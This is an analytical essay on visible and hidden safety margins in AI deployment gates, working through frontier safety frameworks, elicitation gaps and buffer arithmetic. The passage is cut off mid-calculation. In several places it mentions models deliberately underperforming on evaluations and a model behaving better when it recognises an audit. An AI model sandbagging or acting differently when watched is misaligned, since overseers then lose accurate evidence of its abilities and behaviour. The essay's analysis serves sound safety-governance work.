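# Visible and Hidden Safety Margins in Deployment Decisions Based on AI Evaluations

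## How evaluation results decide whether an AI model is released

Before the largest AI developers release a new model, they test whether it could help someone do great harm, for example by building a biological weapon or attacking a power grid's computers. If the model looks weak enough in the relevant skill, the company releases it with ordinary protections. Otherwise, the company adds protections first, limits who may use the model, or waits. A deployment gate is a rule that ties a model's release, or the safeguards required for release, to evaluation results.

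Developers write most of these rules themselves. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards ("frontier" means the most capable models). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published framework. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and a slightly different nine set conditions for halting a release. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets each company choose its own thresholds and tests.

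The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind matter most here. Each company writes its own, applies it to its own models and revises it when it sees fit. These editions are in force in December 2026:

- Anthropic works under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026. The policy page that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December still lists it as current.
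- Google DeepMind works under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April. It was still the newest edition in late September, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.
- OpenAI works under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the oldest of the three. When the company published a separate document on its legal duties in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

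### The steps of a gate

The easiest gate to follow is the one for help to novices in making biological weapons, which all three companies have.

The decision process starts with a threat model, which describes a feared harm and how it could come about. For example, someone with a science degree and no weapons training might want to grow and release a known pathogen. Experts ask what stops such a person today, and may conclude that it is a lack of laboratory skill more than a lack of published information.

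The capability threshold is the level of dangerous real-world ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic places it where a system can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's "High" threshold, as METR quotes it, is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" and to extra expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The thresholds differ in whom they cover and how much harm they require, but all of them describe what people could do with the model, which tests cannot measure directly.

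A developer also can't ask volunteers to build a weapon and count the successes, so testers use substitutes. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the large developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, sorts these into three types. The type that requires the least work is a comparison with an older model already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer may stop there. A bottleneck test targets a specific obstacle that experts identified, for instance by checking whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory procedures. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a mock version of the core steps, some with the model and some without, and testers measure the model's "uplift", which is the difference in success rates between the two groups.

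Developers usually combine several kinds of evaluation. Those in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 included uplift trials on acquiring bioweapons, probing by outside experts, long virology tasks and a test of evading DNA suppliers' screening.

The evaluation cut-off is the test result treated as a sign that a model is near or past a capability threshold. It can be a score on one test or a pattern across many. Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds", which may draw on expert opinion as well as scores, and which Rijo describes as sitting marginally below each critical level. Anthropic's current policy is looser, and the company writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It relies instead on a written argument, which it publishes every three to six months in a risk report that assesses the risk its models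 pose and explains the reasoning behind that assessment.

People, rather than cut-offs alone, decide whether a model is released. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. Google DeepMind assigns it to "the appropriate governance function" without saying which body that is, and the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section thin. The decision-makers have room for judgement. At Google DeepMind, they may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely the company plans to offer the model, and whether a rival's public model already has the same ability with weaker protections. If a model reaches an alert threshold but staff conclude that it is still far from the critical level, one permitted response is to change the alert threshold.

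After evaluating a model, the developer releases it, releases it with stronger safeguards, or delays its release. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company has since replaced, Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the threshold, or if they were above it and the required safeguards were in place.

Two of the three companies have already moved from ordinary release to release with extra safeguards because their models might help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under its "ASL-3" safeguards, a stricter package of misuse controls and security. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology and chemistry. The harder decisions now concern higher thresholds, such as those for help with novel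 weapons, severe cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

### Why the score and the threshold are different things

In an invented example, a company's experts believe that a model able to answer 80% of a set of hard laboratory questions would give a novice real help. The company sets its cut-off at 60%. A model that scores 65% then triggers stronger safeguards, even though the experts' best guess is that it is too weak to give that help. The 20 points are a safety margin, the deliberate distance between the evaluation cut-off and the capability threshold.

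The 80% figure is only a guess at which score on this test corresponds to the threshold, and it can be wrong in either direction. A model may answer written questions very well and still be little use to a beginner whose cell cultures keep dying. A capable model may also score badly because it refused to answer, because the testers prompted it poorly, or because it underperformed on purpose. The margin protects against tests that understate ability, but it also causes more false alarms.

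When evaluations understate a model's ability, much of the gap comes from poor elicitation. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompting, tools, repeated tries or further training. In October 2024, Anthropic noted in its policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026) that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason in steps or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

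Google DeepMind points out that even after careful testing, other people may put far more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than the company put into looking for it. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test brings out and the ability users or attackers could later bring out, and a safety margin has to be large enough to cover it.

The safety margin also has to cover growth in a model's abilities between tests. Google DeepMind runs a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions only if their abilities have risen enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. It sets alert thresholds to catch models that might reach a critical level before the next assessment. One measure of growth in abilities is effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra training computation. Anthropic used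 this measure for the buffer in its 2023 policy. In Anthropic's example, three times the computation and a threefold gain in training efficiency make a ninefold "effective scaleup".

The last term is ruling out, which means showing with enough confidence that a model is below a capability threshold. This requires stronger evidence than failing to find the capability. Some gates include a precautionary default, which means the developer treats a model as over the threshold unless it can rule that out. Anthropic had not shown that Claude Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but applied ASL-3 because it could not rule this out.

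Ruling out dangerous capabilities seems to be getting harder. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessments than it would like. In August, after internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Critical is the top level in OpenAI's framework and calls for safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

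### What a triggered gate costs

The most obvious drawback is delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He has an interest in saying so, but a company that holds back a finished product in this market probably does lose some revenue or commercial lead.

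A gate can also deny customers access to a model. Google at first withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Safeguards on a released model have a similar but milder effect. Anthropic's ASL-3 package includes classifiers, which are separate models that screen conversations for signs of weapons work. Such classifiers will sometimes block a vaccine researcher, and Anthropic exempts certain trusted users from them.

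The safeguards also cost money. Besides the classifiers, Anthropic lists continual attack testing, payments to outsiders who find weaknesses, threat intelligence and security controls. The security level that Google DeepMind recommends for models at its biological threshold may involve background checks, a dedicated insider-threat team and round-the-clock incident response. Google DeepMind advises against even higher security for models at its cyber threshold, partly because of "the resulting costs to innovation".

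The people who set the cut-off and later decide whether a model has crossed it work for the company that bears the expense if it has. This is not evidence of bad faith, since a cut-off can be too cautious and better tests can justify moving it. But the company will always have a commercial reason to conclude that the cut-off was too cautious. Anthropic itself writes that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

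### The claim in three parts

In the invented example, the company could publish only the 60% cut-off. The margin would then be hidden, because readers could not tell that the cut-off includes 20 points of caution. The company could instead make the margin visible by publishing its best estimate of 80%, the 20 points it subtracted and its reason for subtracting them. The claim examined here, that visible margins are better, combines three propositions that need separate evidence.

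1. Hidden margins erode. When a gate is expensive, developers gradually use up the caution inside a cut-off, without new evidence that less caution is enough. This is awkward to test, because outsiders cannot easily measure the shrinking of something they could not see to begin with.
2. Visible margins hold up better. A developer that has stated a size and a reason finds it harder to cut the margin, and so keeps more of it for longer under the same pressure. Stated margins that vanished as soon as they became inconvenient would count against this.
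3. Visible margins leave an honest record. Outsiders can see how much caution the developer intended, whether it kept to that amount, and what reason it gave for any change. This could be true even if the second proposition is false, since a company that drops a stated margin leaves behind the earlier edition in which it made the promise.

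## How to tell a visible margin from a hidden one

The margin in the invented example was easy to recognise once the company published its best estimate of 80%, its cut-off of 60% and its reason for the 20 points between them. Real policies are messier, and five questions help to sort them:

1. Does the developer state that there is a margin?
2. How large is it?
3. In what unit does the developer measure it?
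4. What is it for?
5. Who may reduce it, and how?

A margin is visible if the developer answers the first four questions and keeps those answers separate from its best estimate of where the danger begins. Any number it gives needs a clear unit. If a company announces a 60% cut-off with "a 20% margin", its estimate of the danger point could be a score of 80% (20 points higher) or 72% (a fifth higher).

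The margin's unit also has to be tied to test results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the usual practice as choosing a buffer in effective compute, or "some n-months in human time", and then finding a test result that indicates the model is still that far from the threshold. The second step translates compute or months into test scores. If the developer doesn't publish that translation, readers know how large a margin it intended but can't check whether the test result provides it.

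The reason for a margin determines what would justify a smaller one. If the 20 points are there because testers had only a week for elicitation, a month of elicitation is a fair argument for reducing them. Without a stated reason, almost any good news about the model could be used to argue for a smaller margin.

The fifth question is how easily the margin can shrink. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises developers to agree on capability thresholds while designing an evaluation rather than debate them while running it. That advice seems at least as important for margins, because people who know a model's score know exactly how much margin they would have to give up for the model to pass.

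### Partly visible margins

Developers who publish a margin usually answer only some of the questions. The most common type is the unsized margin, which a developer announces without saying how big it is. European rules permit this. The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025), which AI companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires a "safety margin" when a company decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, for under-elicitation, and for people getting around the safeguards, but the Code requires only that its size be "appropriate" for the risk.

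A margin with a precise size could also be visible to a regulator but hidden from everyone else. Companies that sign the code give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to their frameworks, but they publish only summaries, and only "as necessary".

In 2024, Anthropic had a safety margin that its staff knew about but outsiders struggled to find. A member of its alignment stress-testing team explained the staff's terms for it in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online discussion of that year's revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The "red line" was the capability threshold. The "yellow line" was supposed to be lower, because it was the test score past which Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model had reached the red line. One critic had accused Anthropic of passing off a real threshold as a yellow line, but withdrew the charge after other participants went through the policy's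 wording with him.

The staff explanations are not quite consistent either. In *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, an earlier discussion, another employee described two margins. Yellow lines were a buffer before the red lines, which were themselves a buffer of 6x effective compute before "actually-dangerous situations". The stress-testing team member instead placed the red line where dangerous capabilities "would definitely be present", which would leave only the margin between the yellow and red lines.

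### What does not count as a margin

Frameworks contain several other kinds of caution that look like margins, and the most similar is a precautionary default. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic expected that it might have to apply its default for "a substantial period" before models were demonstrably close to a threshold. The default determines what the company does when the evidence is unclear, but it doesn't set a distance between the cut-off and the threshold. It may add a good deal of caution, but the amount depends on how much evidence the decision-makers demand, and they could demand less for the next model without changing the rule's wording.

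Layered safeguards take effect after a model has triggered the gate. For models that need ASL-3 protection, version 2.2 calls for a series of defences, each meant to catch misuse that the earlier ones missed. These defences reduce the harm a dangerous model can do, but they don't make the gate trigger earlier. A developer that places its cut-off exactly at its best estimate of the danger point has no safety margin, even if its safeguards are excellent.

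The spacing between tests is easy to confuse with a margin because developers have used the same unit for both, and even the same number. In its first framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every 6x increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It also promised an "adequate safety buffer" but didn't specify its size. In 2023, Anthropic used 6x as the size of its buffer and spaced its tests 4x apart. More frequent tests can partly make up for a small margin. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safety measures for general-purpose AI, notes that other industries add inspections where a large margin is impractical. Frequent testing limits how much a model can improve between tests, but it doesn't help if every test understates the model's ability in the same way.

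A pessimistic forecast also counts as a margin only if it triggers some action. When Anthropic evaluated Claude 3 Opus in 2024, its teams informally estimated the chance that three more months of better elicitation would take the model past its yellow lines: 30% for autonomy, 30% for at least one of the lines for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 5% for cyberattacks. A reader of *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* asked how high the probability would have to be before Anthropic treated a line as already crossed. An Anthropic employee answered that it was reasonable to keep going "basically regardless of the probability", because the yellow lines were already buffers and crossing one would force a pause. The forecasts helped Anthropic decide where more research was needed. They would have been a margin if Anthropic had also adopted a rule such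 as "pause if the chance exceeds 20%".

### Where to look for a hidden margin

Developers can add caution at almost any step between the threat model and the final score, and most of these steps look like technical details. Five deserve a close look:

- The pass mark is the obvious one, as with the bare 60% in the invented example.
- Testers can choose tasks that are easier than the feared activity. The employee in *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the example of a self-replication test that leaves out one step, registering a misspelt web domain. A model that fails the shortened test would also fail the full one, so the shortcut errs on the safe side, but by an amount that is hard to measure.
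- Most thresholds compare the model with some baseline, such as what people can do without it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that many frameworks compare new models with earlier AI systems instead, which can make growing danger look like acceptable progress. If the baseline rises with every release, the same sentence permits a more dangerous model each year. In 2023 Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from its baseline to avoid this "race to the bottom".
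- The number of tries can matter more than the pass mark. A model that usually fails a task may still succeed once if testers let it try ten times.
- The wording of the threshold can be strict or lenient without anyone noticing. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* finds that developers often fail to specify whether they have a novice or an expert attacker in mind. A model that looks harmless in a novice's hands may be far more useful to an expert.

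*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* treats it as ordinary engineering practice for a designer to accept a lower safety factor by assuming worse conditions. This moves some of the margin out of the stated safety factor and hides it in the assumptions. The structure may be just as safe, but a reader has to redo the analysis with realistic assumptions to find out how much margin it has.

Hidden margins can be smaller than they seem because other choices in the evaluation offset them. Easy tasks and generous retries tend to make a gate trigger early, but weak elicitation tends to make it trigger late. Someone who sees only the pass mark can't tell how much margin remains, if any.

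### Anthropic's 2023 buffer

Anthropic announced an unusually explicit margin in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, writing that it had "aimed to set the size of our safety buffer to 6x", measured in effective compute. It would test its models after every 4x increase, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. The buffer was mainly there because models grow in large steps and serious tests take time, so a model could pass a threshold before anyone had checked. Changes to the policy needed approval from Anthropic's board, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of its governing bodies, although a separate clause dealt with tests that proved overly conservative.

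On paper, that answers all five questions, but the buffer was smaller than "6x" suggests. If a model falls just short of the cut-off in one test, it may have four times the effective compute by the next. The threshold is at six times, so the remaining margin is a factor of 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5. Anthropic wanted training to continue during evaluation, and that growth had to fit within the 1.5. The company also relied on the buffer to cover the weaknesses of tests done halfway through training, and expected that, with the buffer, most released models would not have to be withdrawn if they proved more capable than the tests had indicated.

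Anthropic then had to turn 6x into something testers could use. For autonomy, the feared ability was self-replication, meaning that a model could gather resources, copy itself and survive without human help. The tests were simpler precursors. Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks, including planting a backdoor in a small language model and adding a feature to a web programming library. It intended each task to take a competent human expert roughly two to eight hours.

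A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. Anthropic reasoned that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily. The model reached the cut-off if it passed at least half of the tasks. Anthropic called this threshold "conservative" and wrote that it chose it to implement the safety buffer.

How strict was this rule? Take a model that succeeds on 10% of its tries at every task, and assume that the tries are independent. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so it passes any given task about 65% of the time. Half of five tasks is two and a half, so it needs to pass three. The chance of passing three, four or five is

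10 × 0.651³ × 0.349² + 5 × 0.651⁴ × 0.349 + 0.651⁵ ≈ 0.77.

A model that fails nine tries out of ten would therefore trigger the gate about 77% of the time. The same calculation for other success rates shows how much of the strictness comes from the retries:

| Success rate per try | Chance of passing a task (ten tries) | Chance of reaching the cut-off (ten tries) | Chance of reaching the cut-off (one try) |
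|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50% |

With one try per task, a model would need a 50% success rate to have even odds of triggering the gate, but with ten tries it needs about 7%. Anthropic called the pass mark "conservative", but the retry rule, which it justified separately, also adds a great deal of caution.

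The calculation assumes that all the tasks are equally hard for the model, which is unlikely. A model that always completes two of the tasks and never completes the other three has an average success rate of 40%, and it stays below the cut-off however many tries it gets. Five tasks are also a small sample. A model that could pass 60% of all tasks of this kind would still have about a 32% chance of passing two or fewer of the five. A commenter in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* similarly doubted that five tasks of the same kind as those used for the threshold could give early warning of it.

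The 6x figure does not follow from this arithmetic. Converting a pass mark into a compute buffer requires the score that a model exactly at the threshold would get and the rate at which scores rise with effective compute. For example, if a model at the threshold would pass 80% of the tasks, and six times the effective compute typically raised a model's score from 50% to 80%, a 50% pass mark would give a 6x buffer. Anthropic gave neither figure in the policy, so readers could not tell whether the true buffer was 6x rather than, say, 2x or 30x.

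Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic also used a "50% aggregate success rate" on these tasks to define the ASL-3 threshold itself. If the cut-off and the threshold are the same score, there is no margin between them. I don't think Anthropic meant that, because it described the threshold as "early signs" of self-replication and thought a model at that level would probably be unable to persist in the real world. There was probably some margin between a 50% score and real danger, but it was inside the definition of the threshold, where readers could not measure it.

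The 2023 buffer was thus visible in the policy and hidden in the test. Anyone could read that the buffer was 6x, but unless Anthropic had an unpublished conversion, its own evaluators could not have told whether their test provided it. This reverses the situation with the yellow lines, which staff understood better than the public did.

### Two harder cases

A developer that calls its cut-offs "conservative" tells readers something about its safety margin, but it is not obvious how much. A good test case is METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for developers whose models are behind the most advanced ones, with blanks for each company to fill in. Its cut-offs are scores "set conservatively to err on the side of safety", and METR suggests setting those for dangerous skills well below the scores of both human experts and leading models.

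METR prints some of those reference scores beside the blanks. On one test of laboratory protocols, human experts score 79% and OpenAI's o1-preview model scores 73%. On another, the average expert scores 38% and o1 scores 33%. If a company wrote 60% in the first blank, a reader could see that its cut-off was 19 points below expert level. But those 19 points measure the distance from human performance, and a model might become dangerous well below an expert's score, or only above it. Readers can tell from the word "conservatively" that a margin exists and in which direction, but not how large it is. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify that a system is safe, uses the word more strictly. It treats capability tests as conservative only when the developer demonstrates a large margin, because later improvements, such as better tools built around a model, can make a weak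 model dangerous.

In a footnote to the draft, METR also mentions a safety margin "discussed more below", but never discusses it. In the closing section, however, METR proposes that developers publish two sets of numbers. "Early warning thresholds" are scores below which the developer is confident that a model lacks a dangerous capability. "Hazardous capability indicators" include the developer's best estimate of what a model at the threshold of that capability would score. The difference between the two is a margin in test points, and METR wants developers to log every change to these numbers and justify it publicly. A company that also explained the size of the gap would fully meet the definition of a visible margin, although METR does not use the word "margin" there. METR does use it in *Safety Security Framework*, its 2025 template for companies that follow the EU code, but asks only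 for "appropriate safety margins to account for uncertainty".

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, is harder to classify. It kept the earlier language about margins and changed only a security footnote. A model could keep its ordinary safeguards only if it was "sufficiently far below" the capability thresholds. Anthropic explained that such a model was unlikely to reach them "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", such as better prompting or tools. Anthropic added in a footnote that it included "headroom" in case someone modified the model through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, or stole it in the months after testing, and made it dangerous.

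Anthropic stated that there was a margin and gave specific reasons for it, but it gave no size, saying that estimating these future effects was "very difficult given the state of research today". That is a fair excuse, and more candid than a made-up number, but the margin's size is still unknown. The nearby numbers, 4x effective compute and six months of accumulated improvements, set how soon a model needs a new full assessment, not how large the margin is. If a model was only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than 4x, which amounts to testing sooner because the margin is thin.

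The fifth question shows the largest difference from 2023. Under the first policy, changing the 6x figure required amending a document the board had approved. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided for each model whether it was far enough below the threshold, and shared their decision with the board and the Trust before going ahead. They could accept a smaller margin for one model than for the last without amending the policy.

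Version 2.2 contained one margin that outsiders could examine, though Anthropic did not call it one. A model would reach the lower of the policy's two thresholds for automated AI research if it could do everything that a junior researcher working remotely for the company does. Anthropic would rule this out if the model could not yet do "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" on its own. The margin is the gap between those tasks and the researcher's whole job. There is no number for its size, but both descriptions are public, so an outsider who thinks the gap is too small can explain why.

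## How large a margin the elicitation gap calls for

After allowing for growth between tests, Anthropic's 2023 buffer left a factor of 1.5 for everything else that could go wrong. Whether that was enough depends on how far a test can understate a model's ability, which can happen for five reasons:

- The testers may elicit the model poorly. Better prompts, better tools or more tries would have brought the ability out on the day of the test.
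- Someone may invent a better technique after release, so that the same model can do things no tester could have got from it earlier.
- The developer may train the model further, or build a stronger successor, before the next full assessment.
- Chance may lower the score, because a test has a limited number of questions and a model's answers vary from run to run. This is sampling error.
- The test may measure the wrong thing. The score is then accurate, but the skill behind it matters little for the feared harm.

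Poor elicitation and later techniques together make up the elicitation gap, and they are the errors that researchers have done most to measure.

### How much elicitation can add

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) recounts a 2024 cybersecurity test that shows how large the gap can be. One part of the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark tests whether a model can exploit buffer overflows, which are flaws that let a program write past the end of its allotted memory. GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded on 5% of them. Project Naptime then gave it a new scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. Its success rate rose to 71% on a single attempt and to 100% with several.

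Suppose a company had applied the invented gate from earlier, with a cut-off of 60% and a danger point of 80%, to the first result. The model would have passed, scoring 55 points below the cut-off, and an attacker with a better scaffold could have taken it beyond the danger point without retraining it. To stop this model, the company would have needed a cut-off of 5%, a margin of 75 points, which would have stopped nearly every other model too. This is an extreme case, and a serious tester today would start with a much better scaffold. But Barnett and Thiergart add that even benchmarks without sudden jumps often show steady, significant gains with the same underlying model.

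Gains in percentage points are hard to compare across different tests. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore converts them into a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement. Suppose a model's score on a test rises by 5 points with each doubling of training computation, and giving it a web browser adds 12 points. The browser is then equivalent to 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 doublings, or 2^2.4 ≈ 5.3 times the training computation.

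The researchers surveyed five kinds of published techniques: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and generating better training data. Most improved performance by more than a 5x increase in training computation would, and some by more than a 20x increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, which many people besides the developer could afford. The researchers proposed that developers leave a safety buffer to allow for such gains.

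These figures are now out of date, and they were rough even in 2023. The study involved no new experiments, and published techniques probably work better than average. A technique that gives a 20x gain on mathematics problems may give none in a wet laboratory.

More recent evidence comes mostly from reinforcement learning, a training stage in which developers reward a model for solving tasks. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining loss of many of their models. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of pretraining. If two models from the same company have the same loss, their pretraining was roughly equally good, so a difference in their final abilities mostly reflects what came afterwards.

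That difference can be very large. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have the same loss as one another, but their scores rise from 130 to about 140.

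Is 22 points a lot? The research group Epoch AI has put progress at the frontier at 16.6 points a year, so the step from GPT-4o to o3 is worth about sixteen months of it. (The conversion is loose, because Anthropic's version of the index is not identical to Epoch's.)

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, a November 2026 analysis, Ivanov estimated the same kind of gain across a wider set of models. He fitted the index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their release dates and how well their base models predict text. With text prediction held constant, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), which is 52% of the rate at which the best open models improved overall. If the trend carried over to an old base model, each year of newer post-training methods would add about six months' worth of frontier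 progress.

These numbers probably overstate the gap for a model that customers can reach only through the company's service, since customers can't run large-scale reinforcement learning on it. They are a better guide for a model whose weights are stolen or available for anyone to download. The numbers also describe general ability, and the gain in a specific dangerous skill could be larger or smaller.

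### Growth, chance and the wrong test

A margin for growth between tests depends on a forecast of how fast models will improve, and recent forecasts have been too low. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. Individual companies can improve their models even faster. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, argues that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in two months.

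At that pace, a margin meant to cover three months of growth runs out in one month. The effect is worse when measured in effective compute, because growth compounds. If effective compute normally grows 4x in three months, then at triple speed it grows 4³, or 64x, in the same period. Testing after every 4x increase instead of every three months avoids this problem, as long as the developer can tell when it has reached 4x.

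Sampling error is easier to calculate. If a model answers 65 of 100 independent questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 100), or 4.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs about 9 points either way. Sampling error can therefore account for almost half of a 20-point margin. Four times as many questions would halve the error, but this is expensive when each task takes an expert several hours. Combining benchmarks doesn't remove the error either. Epoch's combined score for Google's Gemini 3 Pro is 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, and the upper end is about three months of frontier progress above the score.

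If a test measures the wrong thing, a larger margin may not help. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model's score on a standard set of cybersecurity questions predicts its score on similar questions, but real attackers don't choose their problems from that set. Many gates also rely on precursors, which are easier skills that developers expect to appear before the dangerous one. If both skills depend on a third factor, they may appear together, and a developer could get no warning even with a very low cut-off on the precursor test.

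More realistic tests, such as the threat simulations that the Frontier Model Forum describes, reduce this risk. But they are costly and tend to have few participants, so they partly replace one source of error with another.

Models that recognise when they are being tested create a further problem. In December 2026, Anthropic published the results of automated alignment audits, which look for misaligned behaviour, for four Claude models of the same generation. The average score for such behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the strongest. But Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better partly because it recognised the audit. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that Anthropic calls this evidence preliminary. In a capability test, a model that recognises the test might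 underperform on purpose, and more retries would not necessarily reveal its full ability. If recognition grows with ability, a correction that developers worked out on last year's models will be too small for this year's models.

### Adding the errors up

On a multiplicative scale such as effective compute, the simplest calculation uses only two errors:

buffer needed = growth between tests × later gain that the test did not count

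With tests every 4x and a later gain of 5x, the typical minimum in the 2023 survey, the buffer has to be 4 × 5 = 20x. Anthropic's was 6x. The same formula gives the widest spacing between tests that a 6x buffer allows:

| Later gain | Buffer needed, tests every 4x | Buffer needed, tests every 2x | Widest spacing with a 6x buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 6x | 3x | 4x |
| 5x | 20x | 10x | 1.2x |
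| 20x | 80x | 40x | none |

In the last row, the later gain alone exceeds the buffer, so testing more often can't save it.

The 20x figure assumes that the model is just under the cut-off at one test and grows by the full 4x before the next. It also assumes that the new technique helps with the dangerous skill as much as it helps on benchmarks, and works as well on the larger model. Most importantly, it assumes that the developer's own tests missed the gain. Anthropic's tests every three months would have caught part of a slow 5x gain. A company that already uses the best known techniques in its tests needs a margin only for future techniques.

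Once we add the remaining errors, we have to decide how to combine them. The sizes below are invented, except for the 4x growth and the 5x bad case for later techniques. An error's bad case is the value it has a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding. Growth is the exception, because the testing schedule fixes it at 4x.

| Source of error | Typical size | Bad case |
|---|---|---|
| Growth between tests | 4x | 4x |
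| Later techniques | 3x | 5x |
| Poor elicitation | 1.5x | 3x |
| Sampling error | 1x | 1.5x |
| Wrong test | 1x | 3x |

The most cautious method is to multiply all the bad cases, which gives 4 × 5 × 3 × 1.5 × 3 = 270x. If the errors are independent, this is far too pessimistic, because the chance that all four uncertain errors exceed their bad cases is 0.05⁴, or about six in a million.

The usual alternative for independent errors is the root-sum-of-squares, which is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. Because these errors multiply, the calculation uses their logarithms. Applied to all five bad cases, it gives a buffer of only 14x, less than the 20x needed for growth and later techniques alone. The method assumes that errors are as likely to help as to hurt, so that they partly cancel out. That is roughly true of sampling error, but growth here isn't random, and later techniques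 don't make a released model weaker.

A better calculation counts the typical sizes in full and applies the root-sum-of-squares only to the uncertainty around them. The typical sizes multiply to 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18x. The bad cases exceed the typical ones by factors of 5/3, 2, 1.5 and 3, and these combine as follows:

√[(ln 5/3)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 3)²] ≈ 1.45, and e^1.45 ≈ 4.3

The buffer therefore needs to be about 18 × 4.3, or 77x. This estimate also assumes that the uncertainties follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

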